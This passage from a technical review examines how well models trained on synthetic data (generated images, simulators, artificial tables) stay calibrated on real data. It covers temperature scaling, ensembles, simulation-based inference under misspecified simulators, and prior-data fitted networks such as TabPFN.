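Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture that matches a text description. They can produce training images for almost any object, and the description provides the label. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained on such images with networks trained on photographs. It tested them mainly on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes.

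For one classifier, they varied both the number of generated images and the kind of description used to produce them.

| Description given to the generator | Accuracy, 1 million images | ECE, 1 million images | Accuracy, 16 million images | ECE, 16 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 44% | 0.33 | 51% | 0.28 |
| Class name in a stock phrase | 45% | 0.30 | 55% | 0.23 |
| Class name and a caption | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |

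The stock phrases put words such as "high-quality photo of" before the class name, while the captions described a whole scene, such as a man holding a fish. More varied descriptions produce more varied images, and one million captioned images gave a lower ECE than 16 million made from class names alone. If the classifier was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 75% and 79% in all six cases. Better training data would then have lowered ECE by bringing accuracy closer to confidence, which hardly changed.

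Generated images came closest to real ones in training CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify photographs by matching them with class names. With 371 million training images, CLIP had an ECE of 0.16 and an accuracy of 55% when trained on generated images, compared with 0.14 and 66% when trained on real ones. In this case, the switch to synthetic data hurt accuracy more than calibration. Training on a mixture of the two gave an ECE of 0.11 and an accuracy of 66%, but a network trained partly on real images is no longer a zero-shot model.

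Singh and colleagues suggest that the generated images work well because diffusion models are trained on pictures from the web, which is also where ImageNet's photographs come from. Real photographs therefore shaped the training data indirectly. A game engine or physics code is not trained on photographs, so we can infer little from these results about how well its images would work as training data.

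The results on harder images fit this explanation. Networks trained on generated images were still fairly well calibrated on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sketches and other renditions common on the web. They did poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually difficult to classify. Networks trained on photographs also did poorly there, though generally less so. Another network in the study, SynCLR, learned from 600 million generated images and performed well, but its final layer was trained on real ImageNet photographs.

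Training on generated images also made low confidence a less reliable sign of unfamiliar input. The team tested each network on ImageNet photographs, which counted as familiar, and on unfamiliar photographs from three other collections of scenes and wildlife. A ResNet50, a standard classifier, trained on 1.2 million photographs had an 86% chance of being less confident on an unfamiliar picture than on a familiar one. With the same number of generated images, the chance was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. For CLIP, the figures were 76% with photographs and 72% with generated images.

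### Synthetic images that imitate the target

In the search-and-rescue study, a calibration correction carried over from simulated to real images when confidence and accuracy were related in the same way in both. Someone who knows the conditions in which a model will be used can try to create this match by generating held-out images that imitate those conditions.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, did this for 40 segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. Their procedure needs no photographs of the new conditions:

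1. Train an add-on to Stable Diffusion on Cityscapes, so that it draws a street scene to fit a given map of labelled pixels.
2. Take label maps from other Cityscapes photographs and ask for each scene "in fog", "in rain", "in snow", "in night" or "in india".
3. Run the segmentation network on the generated pictures and fit temperatures, using the original maps as the true labels.
4. Apply those temperatures to real photographs taken in the same conditions.

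The temperatures lowered ECE for 100% of the networks in rain, 95% in snow, 92.5% in fog, 90% at night and 72.5% on Indian roads. They worked clearly better than temperatures fitted on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, but less well than those fitted on real photographs of the new conditions.

The share of networks that improved is a lenient measure, because it includes networks with even a tiny reduction in ECE. Networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, and almost any moderate temperature above 1 improves calibration in an overconfident network by lowering its confidence. One of the team's checks suggests that much of the improvement came from this general reduction in confidence. They fitted temperatures on generated scenes from 28 places, seasons and kinds of weather together, and every network improved in rain even when they left out the rainy scenes.

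Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, used far fewer images. They tested 35 networks, CLIP and related models, trained on pictures and captions from the web. They used a language model to write descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion to generate one image per class, then fitted one temperature per network on those images. On four groups of classes from a collection of sketches, this reduced the average ECE from 0.17 to 0.07. It often calibrated the networks better than a temperature fitted on real ImageNet photographs.

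One picture per class is enough because the temperature is the only number to fit. With real photographs, the benefit levelled off after 40 to 50 images, even in tasks with hundreds of classes. Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of animals and vehicles, also improved calibration on the sketches, so the held-out pictures didn't need to show the objects being classified.

Tu and colleagues fitted temperatures on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and other renditions. The average ECE of the web-trained networks fell to about 0.05, but that of the networks trained on ImageNet rose to about 0.15. The rise agrees with the earlier finding of Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse under distribution shift.

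Both studies corrected models trained on real images, so they don't show whether the method works for a model trained in simulation, and it may not. A network trained on photographs of clear streets is likely to be overconfident on both generated and real foggy streets, because both differ from its training data. But a network trained on renders may make few mistakes on new renders if they resemble the ones it was trained on. The fitted temperature would then be too low for photographs, unless the new images came from a different generator or showed conditions that the training renders lacked.

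### Ensembles and dropout sampling

Two other methods need no held-out data at all. An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. For each input, the user averages their probabilities:

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)},$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to label $k$. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. Suppose two networks give "road" a probability of 0.9, while a third gives it 0.2 and "pavement" 0.8. Their average confidence in their own answers is 0.87, but the ensemble's confidence in "road" is only 0.67. In general,

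$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)},$$

so the ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is equally confident only if they have a top label in common.

*Dropout sampling* gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Dropout sampling continues this after training, when all units would normally be on, by running each input through the network several times and averaging the results.

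Li and colleagues tested an ensemble of three networks and dropout sampling with five passes on the driving scenes. They averaged raw scores instead of probabilities, which also lowers confidence when the networks predict different labels. The networks had already been trained further on unlabelled street photographs, so they are not zero-shot models and start from lower ECEs than the unadapted networks. The table shows class-averaged ECEs on real streets for the networks first trained on images from the game.

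| Correction | DeepLabV2 | Transformer, DAFormer set-up | Transformer, MIC set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.126 | 0.104 |
| Temperature fitted on game images | 0.188 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.190 | 0.104 | 0.071 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.170 | 0.091 | 0.065 |
| Single network trained on real streets | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.059 |

The ensemble reduced ECE by 26% to 37%, more than dropout sampling or a temperature fitted on game images. Its calibration was close to the real-trained network's in one set-up but much worse in another. When training started from SYNTHIA, the ensembles' ECEs were still about twice those of the real-trained networks. It is unknown whether ensembles help as much when the networks have seen no street photographs.

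There is a limit to what averaging can do if every member trains on the same simulator. For an answer that all members agree on, let $s$ be the probability that it is right in the simulator and $r$ the probability that it is right in reality, as before. If member $m$ has confidence $s + e_m$, the ensemble's error is

$$\bar{q} - r = (s - r) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m.$$

The errors $e_m$ come from the random starting point and the limits of training, and they partly cancel in the average. The simulator's error, $s - r$, is the same for every member, so adding members doesn't reduce it.

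In the earlier example of two minerals, a perfectly trained model was overconfident by 12 points when the instrument read 1 too high. A hundred such models would all give the same probabilities, so their average would be just as overconfident. A user who judged uncertainty by how much the models disagreed would see no warning.

Ensembles can help more on inputs outside the simulator's support. The training data don't determine the right probabilities there, so the members' predictions can differ, and averaging them then lowers the confidence. But networks of the same design share built-in tendencies, and they may all misidentify a patch of glare as the same part of a satellite. Dropout sampling has even less variety because every pass uses weights from a single training run.

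Training each ensemble member on a different renderer would reveal some of the simulator's error as disagreement between members. Faults shared by all the renderers, such as the same simplified model of shiny metal, would remain hidden.

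## Can physical quantities inferred with a simulator be trusted?

Nobody can read an infection rate off a list of case counts the way they can label a photograph of a street. Scientists estimate such hidden quantities, called *parameters*, by finding the values that make a simulator produce data like those they observed. In *simulation-based inference*, a neural network trained on simulations does this and returns a posterior. A wrong posterior can go unnoticed because the true parameters behind real observations are typically impossible to collect, as Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues note in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025).

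### From prior to posterior

Suppose the parameters are the amplitude and frequency of a pendulum, and the measurement is a curve of 200 positions over 10 seconds. The procedure is:

1. Draw an amplitude and a frequency from the *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before any measurement.
2. Run the simulator with these values to get a curve.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times, and train a network to give high probability to the values that produced each curve.
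4. Give the trained network a real curve and read off the posterior.

The classical way to compute a posterior uses the likelihood, the probability of the data at each parameter value. Rosso and Mayo explain that for many simulators, computing the likelihood requires integrating over hidden random variables or running solvers that are too computationally demanding to be practical. The network needs only the simulator's output. Usually, one part of the network compresses the measurement into a few numbers, called *summaries*, and another turns the summaries into a distribution.

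Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $x$ for the data and $q(\theta \mid x)$ for the network's posterior. Training maximises the average of $\log q(\theta \mid x)$ over simulated pairs, which splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)}[\log q(\theta \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[\log p(\theta \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid x)\big)\big].$$

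The first term doesn't depend on the network. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible network therefore returns the simulator's exact posterior for every $x$ the simulator can produce. As with classifiers, the objective doesn't determine the output for measurements the simulator could not have produced.

### Simulation-based calibration

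The standard test of such a network is *simulation-based calibration*:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate data with it.
3. Run the network on the data and draw, say, 99 values from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the value from step 1. This count, between 0 and 99, is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and check that all ranks are about equally common.

If the posterior is exact, the original value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the original value has a 1% chance of taking each rank. If the posterior is too narrow, the original value often lies outside the range of the draws, and the histogram of ranks is U-shaped. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a shifted posterior produces a slope. With several parameters, each gets its own histogram, so the test can miss errors in how they depend on one another.

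Passing the test is necessary for a correct posterior but not sufficient. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, point out that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior also gives uniform ranks. (Their appendix has the U and the hump the wrong way round.)

The more serious limit is that steps 1 to 3 all take place inside the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out friction, and a real pendulum starts with an amplitude of 8 that shrinks by about 10% per second, reaching 2.9 after 10 seconds. The best-fitting undamped curve has a constant amplitude of about 5.1. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the simulator's exact posterior gives a 90% interval of about 5.06 ± 0.02. A network that returned this posterior would pass simulation-based calibration, but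 its interval would miss the true starting amplitude by more than a hundred times the interval's half-width.

### Wrong network or wrong simulator?

A posterior can be too narrow even when the simulator is right. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested neural methods and variants of approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that keeps the parameter values whose simulations resemble the data. Every algorithm they benchmarked could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging the posteriors of several networks gave a more reliable result.

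Such errors persist in recent systems, though they are often small. In *OneFlowSBI*, Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) trained one network to answer many kinds of questions about a simulator and checked its posteriors on 1,000 new simulations for each of ten standard tasks. Coverage was close to the stated level on eight tasks and slightly too low on a ninth, but the network was clearly overconfident on the tenth, where the data include many uninformative values.

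*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* argues that overconfidence harms science more than underconfidence. If research advances by ruling out hypotheses, a posterior that is too narrow is worse because it may rule out the correct value, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some wrong ones.

Simulation-based calibration can expose the network's own errors, and more simulations, a better network or an ensemble can reduce them. None of these corrects a pendulum simulator that leaves out friction. Such a simulator is misspecified under the broad definition in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024), which applies when the simulator's posterior for a real observation differs from the true probability of the parameters given that observation. Unlike the definition that O'Callaghan and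 colleagues use, it also covers a simulator that reproduces the data only with the wrong parameter values.

### Detecting a wrong simulator

Researchers can check for simulator error by running the summary network on real and simulated data and measuring the distance between the two sets of summaries. A large distance means the network is working on inputs unlike its training data. The check is much stronger with many real observations than with one, since a single observation can only be identified as unusual. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* describes a more detailed version, which infers what each real observation would have looked like without the simulator's error. The difference between the inferred and actual observations indicates how the simulator is wrong.

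A *posterior predictive check* draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new data with them and compares the results with the real observation. On the raw curves, it would reveal the friction missing from the simulator, because every simulated pendulum would keep swinging at full amplitude.

But either check can miss a fault that resembles a change in the parameters. O'Callaghan and colleagues used an undamped simulator to infer the parameters of a damped pendulum from compressed summaries instead of raw curves. In the summaries, damping looked mostly like a smaller amplitude, so the real data could look normal. The predictive check misleadingly favored the standard network, which was trained only on simulations. Its predictive distance was 0.22, compared with 0.60 and 0.78 for two versions of a method designed to be robust, but its posteriors gave the true parameters a far lower probability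 than theirs did.

Working on raw data doesn't always help. For the instrument that reads too high by a fixed amount, a wrong parameter value reproduces the readings exactly, so a predictive check doesn't detect the error.

The checks are also more informative for some tasks than for others. When Elsemüller and colleagues inferred the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution, the predictive distance hardly changed with wrong noise or contaminated readings, probably because such simple simulated data carry little information. In a task with 256-pixel images, the predictive distance closely tracked the true error.

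### Remedies that use no known parameters

The simplest remedy, noisy posterior estimation, needs no real data. It adds random errors, mostly small but occasionally large, to the simulated summaries during training, so that the network learns not to rely too heavily on any one summary. It works when the mismatch between the simulator and reality resembles the added noise.

O'Callaghan and colleagues learn the noise from real observations instead. Their method has three stages:

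1. Train one network to imitate the simulator, so that it gives the probability of any data at any parameter value.
2. Assume that a real observation is a simulated one plus normally distributed error. Adjust the size and shape of this error, together with the posterior network, until the real observations become as probable as possible.
3. Freeze the learned error, add it to fresh simulations and train the posterior network on the result.

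A different approach changes the summaries. *Alignment* adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between real and simulated summaries:

$$\text{loss} = -\log q(\theta \mid \phi(x)) + \lambda\, d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_{\text{real}})\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the summary network, $d$ a distance between the two groups of summaries and $\lambda$ here the weight of the penalty. The distance can be a statistical one, or it can come from a second network that tries to tell real summaries from simulated ones while $\phi$ learns to defeat it. Either way, the summary network has to drop features that give away where the data came from.

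*Self-consistency* training uses Bayes' rule. For any observation, the ratio $p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)/p(\theta \mid x)$ equals $p(x)$, so it is the same for every $\theta$. If the ratio varies with $\theta$ when computed with the network's posterior, that posterior is wrong. The training loss penalises this variation on real observations. This brings the network closer to the simulator's own posterior for real data, but it does not correct errors in the simulator.

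O'Callaghan and colleagues compared these methods using 100,000 simulations, and 10,000 unlabelled observations for the methods that need them. The table shows the difference between actual and stated coverage, averaged over all levels. Zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence, and −0.5 would mean no interval contained the true value. The learned error in the last column can vary with the parameters.

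| Fault missing from the simulator | Standard network | Fixed noise | Alignment | Self-consistency | Learned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells die in the core of a tumour | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Some weekend infections reported on Monday | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.48 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum readings with 20% noise, not 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.39 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Stars with fewer metals than the prior assumes | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.24 | −0.49 | 0.01 |
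| Pendulum with friction | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

The learned error model did best overall, but the observations in all five rows came from modified simulators, so the table is not direct evidence about real instruments. The model also made the network underconfident on the noisy pendulum task. When the epidemic simulator was exactly right, the learned error model scored 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the standard network, because the learned error never quite shrank to zero. O'Callaghan and colleagues advise against using the model with very few observations, although about ten were enough in the tumour task.

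Every method failed to handle friction. The learned error averages zero, so it can widen a posterior but cannot represent a curve that fades over time.

The self-consistency results conflict with an earlier test. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) reports large gains under a wrong prior from as few as four unlabelled observations, in a task where fixed noise and alignment both failed. In the star task, which also has a wrong prior, self-consistency was among the worst methods. One possible reason is that O'Callaghan and colleagues used a learned approximation of the likelihood, which may have been poor for unusual stars. The earlier test used a two-dimensional normal model, whose likelihood has a simple formula.

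### Does the parameter keep its meaning?

The main objection to correcting a simulator without known parameters is that the method ignores some differences between simulated and real data, and these may carry information about the parameter. After the correction, $\theta$ may no longer be the physical quantity the scientist wanted to measure.

Suppose $\theta$ has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the simulator adds noise with a variance of 1. Simulated readings then have a variance of 5, but real readings have a variance of 9. The table shows two possible explanations and the correct 90% interval for a reading of 4.5 under each.

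| Explanation | Correct interval for $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| The real noise has a variance of 5 | 2.0 ± 2.5 |
| The real values of $\theta$ have a variance of 8 | 4.0 ± 1.6 |

If everything is normally distributed, both explanations predict the same distribution of readings, so unlabelled data cannot show which is true. With the prior held fixed, an error model treats the extra variance as noise and gives the first interval. If the second explanation is true, the uncorrected network's interval, 3.6 ± 1.5, was much closer to the correct one.

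Elsemüller and colleagues measured this effect with images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to recover a sharp digit from a blurred one, and used 1,000 unlabelled images with some fault in place of real data. The table gives the error of the recovered digits for adversarial alignment with a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Fault in the stand-in images | Standard network | Fixed noise | Alignment |
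|---|---|---|---|
| More blur | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 0.326 | 0.176 | 0.207 |
| Two rows turned black | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Digits from a collection with smaller margins | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.344 |

Alignment helped when the camera caused the mismatch but hurt when the digits themselves were different. In the last row, the unfamiliar margins were part of what the network was supposed to recover, and alignment trained it to ignore them. Statistical alignment with a penalty weight of 1 made the real and simulated summaries indistinguishable in all four cases, but only by removing nearly all the information from them. A small distance between summaries is therefore not evidence of success when the network was trained to reduce that distance.

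Elsemüller and colleagues defend alignment but accept that it estimates a different posterior, the one the data would give if they were cleaned up. They consider this legitimate when the discrepancy is contamination, and suggest keeping an aligned network only if its predictive distance is lower than the standard network's. This rule would have caught the harm in the last case of the digit task, where the distance rose from 0.081 to 0.152, but it would not catch a fixed offset.

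Another reply is that alignment often keeps the posterior near the truth in practice. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) shows this for a model of animal populations and a model of random motion, where the standard posterior moved far from the true value. But Elsemüller and colleagues note that the paper based its claim of robustness to a shifted prior on a single observation, and they could not reproduce the result.

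O'Callaghan and colleagues argue for stating the assumption openly. In their method, $\theta$ remains the simulator's parameter, and a scientist can check whether the learned error makes physical sense. In the epidemic task, most of the learned error was in two of the six summaries. But the star task shows that good coverage doesn't mean the simulator really has the learned error. The simulator of spectra was correct and only the prior was wrong, so the extra noise was compensating for the prior.

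Some methods aim to recover the parameter value whose simulated summaries come closest to the observed ones, rather than the true value. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) tests such a method on contaminated data with a one-parameter model. The method first uses an extra round of simulation to discard parameter values whose output is far from the observation, then uses an error model to handle the remaining mismatch. The 95% intervals from two versions of the method covered the closest-fitting value 98% and 85% of the time, while those from a standard network and from one with only an error model almost never did. If the parameter is a physical constant, an interval can reliably cover the closest-fitting value and still miss the constant.

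### Correcting with known parameters

Measurements with known parameters settle the question of meaning directly. Wehenkel and colleagues have in mind cases where such measurements are expensive but possible, such as laboratory analysis of a few samples from an industrial process. Their method, RoPE (robust posterior estimation), works as follows:

1. Train a posterior network on simulations as usual.
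2. For each real measurement with a known parameter, simulate at that parameter value, and fine-tune a copy of the summary network so that the real summary matches the average simulated one.
3. Run fresh simulations at parameter values from the prior, and match the new real observations to them by *optimal transport*, which spreads each observation's weight over the simulations so that the total distance between matched summaries is small.
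4. Take the posterior for a real observation to be the weighted average of the posteriors for the simulations matched to it.

If a real observation has a weight of 0.7 on a simulation whose posterior centres on 20° and 0.3 on one whose posterior centres on 26°, its own posterior is a 70:30 mixture of the two, with a mean of 21.8°. The setting $\gamma$ controls how widely the weights spread. If it is too small, each observation's posterior is based on only a few simulations and may be overconfident. If it is very large, every simulation gets equal weight and the posterior becomes the prior.

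In the strict version of the matching, each simulation also receives the same total weight. The average posterior over all the real observations is then the average over all the simulations, which approaches the prior as the number of simulations grows. Correct posteriors must average to the prior, but a method that returned the prior every time would also pass this test, just as it would pass simulation-based calibration. A looser version lets the method discard some simulations, which helps when the prior is wrong.

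Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four synthetic tasks and two real devices, with 2,000 labelled evaluation cases for each. One device is a light tunnel in which a camera photographs a light source through two polarisers. The task is to infer the colour setting and the dimming from the image, and the simulator draws little more than a coloured hexagon. In the other device, fans push air through a chamber, and the task is to infer the position of a hatch from pressure readings.

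Across the six tasks, RoPE was the only method whose posteriors were consistently well calibrated or slightly underconfident while being clearly narrower than the prior. Networks trained directly on the labelled measurements matched or overtook it on some tasks as the number of labels grew, but they tended to be overconfident. On the light tunnel, RoPE stayed ahead even with more than 1,000 labels. The standard network did best on the epidemic task, apparently because the fault in the simulator hardly mattered there. That result is hard to reconcile with the score of −0.45 for a similar task in the earlier table, though the two studies used different summaries and networks.

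Fine-tuning alone did badly wherever the simulator's flaw mattered. Matching alone, which needs no known parameters, was as good as the full method on three tasks, including the wind tunnel. But on the light tunnel and the pendulum with friction, the labels made a large difference.

RoPE assumes that once the simulated data are known, the real data contain no further information about the parameters. This fails if the simulator omits a parameter that affects the real data. Wehenkel and colleagues reply that the assumption keeps the method from learning accidental patterns in a small labelled set, and that the posteriors for the two tunnels were calibrated even though the assumption held only partly there. RoPE also needs a batch of new observations for the matching. Its successor, described in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), removes this restriction.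 In particle physics, *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies optimal transport to high-dimensional data, using control measurements to correct the simulation.

Ruhlmann and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by correcting the parameters as well as the data. Their method uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. For a starting point $\theta_0$ and a target $\theta_1$, the network learns the velocity $\theta_1 - \theta_0$ at points along the straight line between them. One flow turns a real observation into a plausible simulated counterpart, from which the simulation-trained posterior network produces first guesses of the parameters. A second flow moves these guesses towards the known values in the labelled set. If the simulator ignores a parameter, the first guesses contain no information about it, but the second flow can still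 learn it from the labels.

They trained on 50,000 simulations and 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 labelled pairs, and tested the method on both tunnels, the pendulum with friction and a problem with Gaussian distributions. To score it, they trained a classifier to tell its parameter values from the true ones. The method generally matched or beat the other methods, including RoPE on the Gaussian problem, and its advantage on the tunnels was clearest with few pairs. All the methods improved with more pairs.

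They also ran simulation-based calibration with real pairs from the wind tunnel instead of simulated ones, so that the test measures calibration on real data. On the normal problem with few labelled pairs, RoPE's ranks were closer to uniform than the new method's, probably because RoPE's posteriors stay close to the prior.

### Correcting with text

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, propose correcting for simulator error using text about the conditions of a measurement, which researchers often already have. This could be the instructions given to volunteers in an experiment or a health bulletin from the week of the case counts. A network estimates the error from the text, and the method subtracts this estimate from the observation before running the ordinary posterior network. Their theorem limits the reduction in squared error to a constant times the mutual information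 between the text and the simulator's error, so irrelevant text cannot help.

The main test used a standard artificial problem with four conditions. Each condition shifted the data by a fixed amount and had its own template sentence. A classifier tried to distinguish the method's posterior samples from correct ones, so the ideal score was 0.5, which is chance. The median score over ten runs was 0.758 without correction, 0.719 with text and 0.714 when the exact shift was known. A reconstruction of RoPE scored about 0.90, worse than no correction, but it had only 12 observations to match, whereas Wehenkel and colleagues used 2,000. When the fault was a delay in reporting weekend cases, a simplified RoPE closed 99.8% of the gap to the known correction and text closed 87%.

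Arunkumar and colleagues say their method needs no known parameters. To learn the simulator's error, however, they subtract from each observation the simulator's output at the same inputs, which normally include the unknown parameters. The benchmarks avoid this problem because their "real" data are simulated data plus a shift. Without such matched pairs, the method has to compare whole distributions within each condition, and it is again ambiguous whether a difference comes from a faulty simulator or a change in the parameters.

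The method was also applied to real COVID-19 data, 284 two-week windows from four countries, using a variant that takes its corrections from the misfits of other windows under the same kind of policy. The log loss of its predictions for the observed data fell from 6.93 to 3.16. Nobody knows the true infection parameters for those windows, so the lower loss shows only a better fit to the case counts, which a biased posterior can also achieve.

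## Why do models trained on artificial tables work on real ones?

Most tables of data have no equivalent of a pendulum simulator or a camera renderer, since nobody can simulate a particular bank's loan applicants from first principles. *Prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), of which TabPFN is the best known, avoid this problem by training on millions of random artificial tables that imitate no real table in particular. On many real tables, they now predict better than models that analysts fit and tune for each table separately.

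### Training on random tables

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a typical way to make the training tables:

1. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it.
2. Give each quantity a random formula for computing it from its causes. Quantities without causes start from random noise.
3. Run this process once for every row. Some quantities become columns, one becomes the label, and the rest stay hidden.
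4. Show the network some rows with their labels, called the *context*, and train it to predict the labels of the other rows.

Neuralk-AI also deletes cells in half of the tables to imitate missing data, and discards tables whose labels can't be predicted from their columns. The network is a transformer, a design that lets each row use information from other rows. A user gives the trained network a real table in the same format and gets predictions for the unlabelled rows in one pass.

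Write $\phi$ for the process behind a table, $p(\phi)$ for the distribution of processes in training (the prior), $D$ for the labelled rows and $x^*$ for a new row with unknown label $y^*$. The correct prediction for an artificial table is the *posterior predictive distribution*,

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \phi)\,p(\phi \mid D)\,d\phi.$$

It averages the predictions of all possible processes, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic prior, so the network $q_\theta$ learns to approximate it by minimising the log loss over artificial tables,

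$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi,\,D,\,x^*,\,y^*}\big[-\log q_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, D)\big].$$

For example, suppose there are only two kinds of artificial table, equally common, each with two yes-or-no columns and a yes-or-no label. The label matches column 1 in 90% of rows in the first kind, and column 2 in 90% of rows in the second. A real table has four labelled rows where the columns disagree, and the label matches column 1 in three of them. The first kind of table is then 81 times as likely as the second. For a new row with "yes" in column 1 and "no" in column 2, the probability that the label is "yes" is (81 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/82, or 0.89. Without the labelled rows, it would be 0.5.

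The example also shows why the artificial tables have to be varied. If the label in the real table matched column 1 only 70% of the time, this network would still give about 0.9, the closest rate in its training data.

### In what sense is this zero-shot?

PFNs fit the definition of zero-shot transfer because their weights never change when they are applied to a real table. But a PFN needs labelled real rows as input, while a zero-shot diffraction classifier or satellite pose network does not. The fair comparison is therefore with ordinary models fitted to the same labelled rows.

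A PFN works on real tables in large part because it is given labelled rows from the table as context. Hundreds of these rows provide a lot of information about the table, whereas with domain randomisation a single input often provides little about which setting applies. The rows also show how common each class is, so the PFN doesn't have to rely on the class frequencies in its training data.

### Accuracy on real tables

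TabArena, a public benchmark, ranks models on 51 real datasets. On 16 November 2026, Neuralk-AI's model Seldon, trained only on artificial tables, ranked fourth of 109 entries, and a version with one-eighth as many weights ranked seventh. Seldon also ranked second of 42 on the 103 datasets with independent rows in another benchmark, BeyondArena.

TabArena also gives Elo ratings, as in chess, and sets an untuned random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) at 1000. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) reports a classification rating of 1575 for the PFN TabICLv2. On the usual Elo scale, a 575-point lead means winning about 96% of head-to-head comparisons.

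The PFNs' lead over well-tuned models is smaller. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods for predicting loan defaults on 14 datasets. They measured the chance that a method assigns a higher predicted risk to a random defaulter than to a random non-defaulter. TabPFN-3 scored 0.764, TabICLv2 0.760, and CatBoost, the best conventional method, 0.750. They tuned CatBoost for each dataset but used the PFNs without tuning.

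PFNs helped most when data were scarce. In a separate test on nine of the datasets, without tuning, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677 with 750 loans. With 30,000 loans, the scores were 0.763 and 0.754.

### How close do they come to the Bayesian answer?

A network that computed the posterior predictive distribution exactly would be calibrated on average over artificial tables. To find out how close PFNs come to this, Hülskamp and colleagues used a prior simple enough that they could calculate the right answer by another method. Small neural networks with random weights turned columns into yes-or-no labels. In one version the columns were random numbers, and in another they came from the much more realistic generator behind TabICL.

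The team trained versions of TabICLv2 from scratch on 3.2 million of these tables. They compared the models' predictions with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo on 512 new tables for each size of labelling network, giving the PFN between 4 and 4,096 labelled rows. The two methods had nearly the same log loss, though Monte Carlo, the slower method, did slightly better. With at least 64 labelled rows, the PFN was neither overconfident nor underconfident on average.

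Calibration was good on average, but there were errors on some individual rows. In the closest analysis, with 1,024 or more labelled rows, a tenth of the inputs, most of them near the boundary between "yes" and "no", accounted for over 80% of the difference between the two methods. With 4,096 labelled rows, the PFN's probability was outside the range of all 24 Monte Carlo runs for more than a third of inputs.

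The researchers then multiplied the numbers in the columns by 1.5, 2 or 3 without changing the rule that produced the labels. Such large values had been rare in training, but the correct answer under the prior was still well defined. At every context size from 64 rows up, the PFN fell further behind the Monte Carlo method as the multiplier grew, and this error comes from the network rather than the prior.

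More training removes only some of this error. Hülskamp and colleagues separately trained small versions of TabICLv2 and compared the labels they ranked most likely for rows in real tables. These labels differed for 9.1% of rows after about 10,000 training tables, and for 7.6% after far more tables. On all 51 TabArena datasets, averaging eight full-size networks gave better predictions than the average single network.

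### Rare classes

McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested TabPFN-2.5 on 11 real two-class datasets, varying the rarer class's share of the context from 5% to 50%. The model was well calibrated when the classes were equally common, but its probabilities increasingly favoured the majority class as the context became less balanced.

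However, the test rows were always split evenly between the two classes, so an unbalanced context also meant a label shift. Suppose the rare class makes up 10% of the context and a new row gives no evidence either way. The correct probability of the rare class is 0.1 if new rows have the same class balance as the context, but 0.5 in the balanced test set. A model calibrated for the context's class balance would therefore have looked biased in this test.

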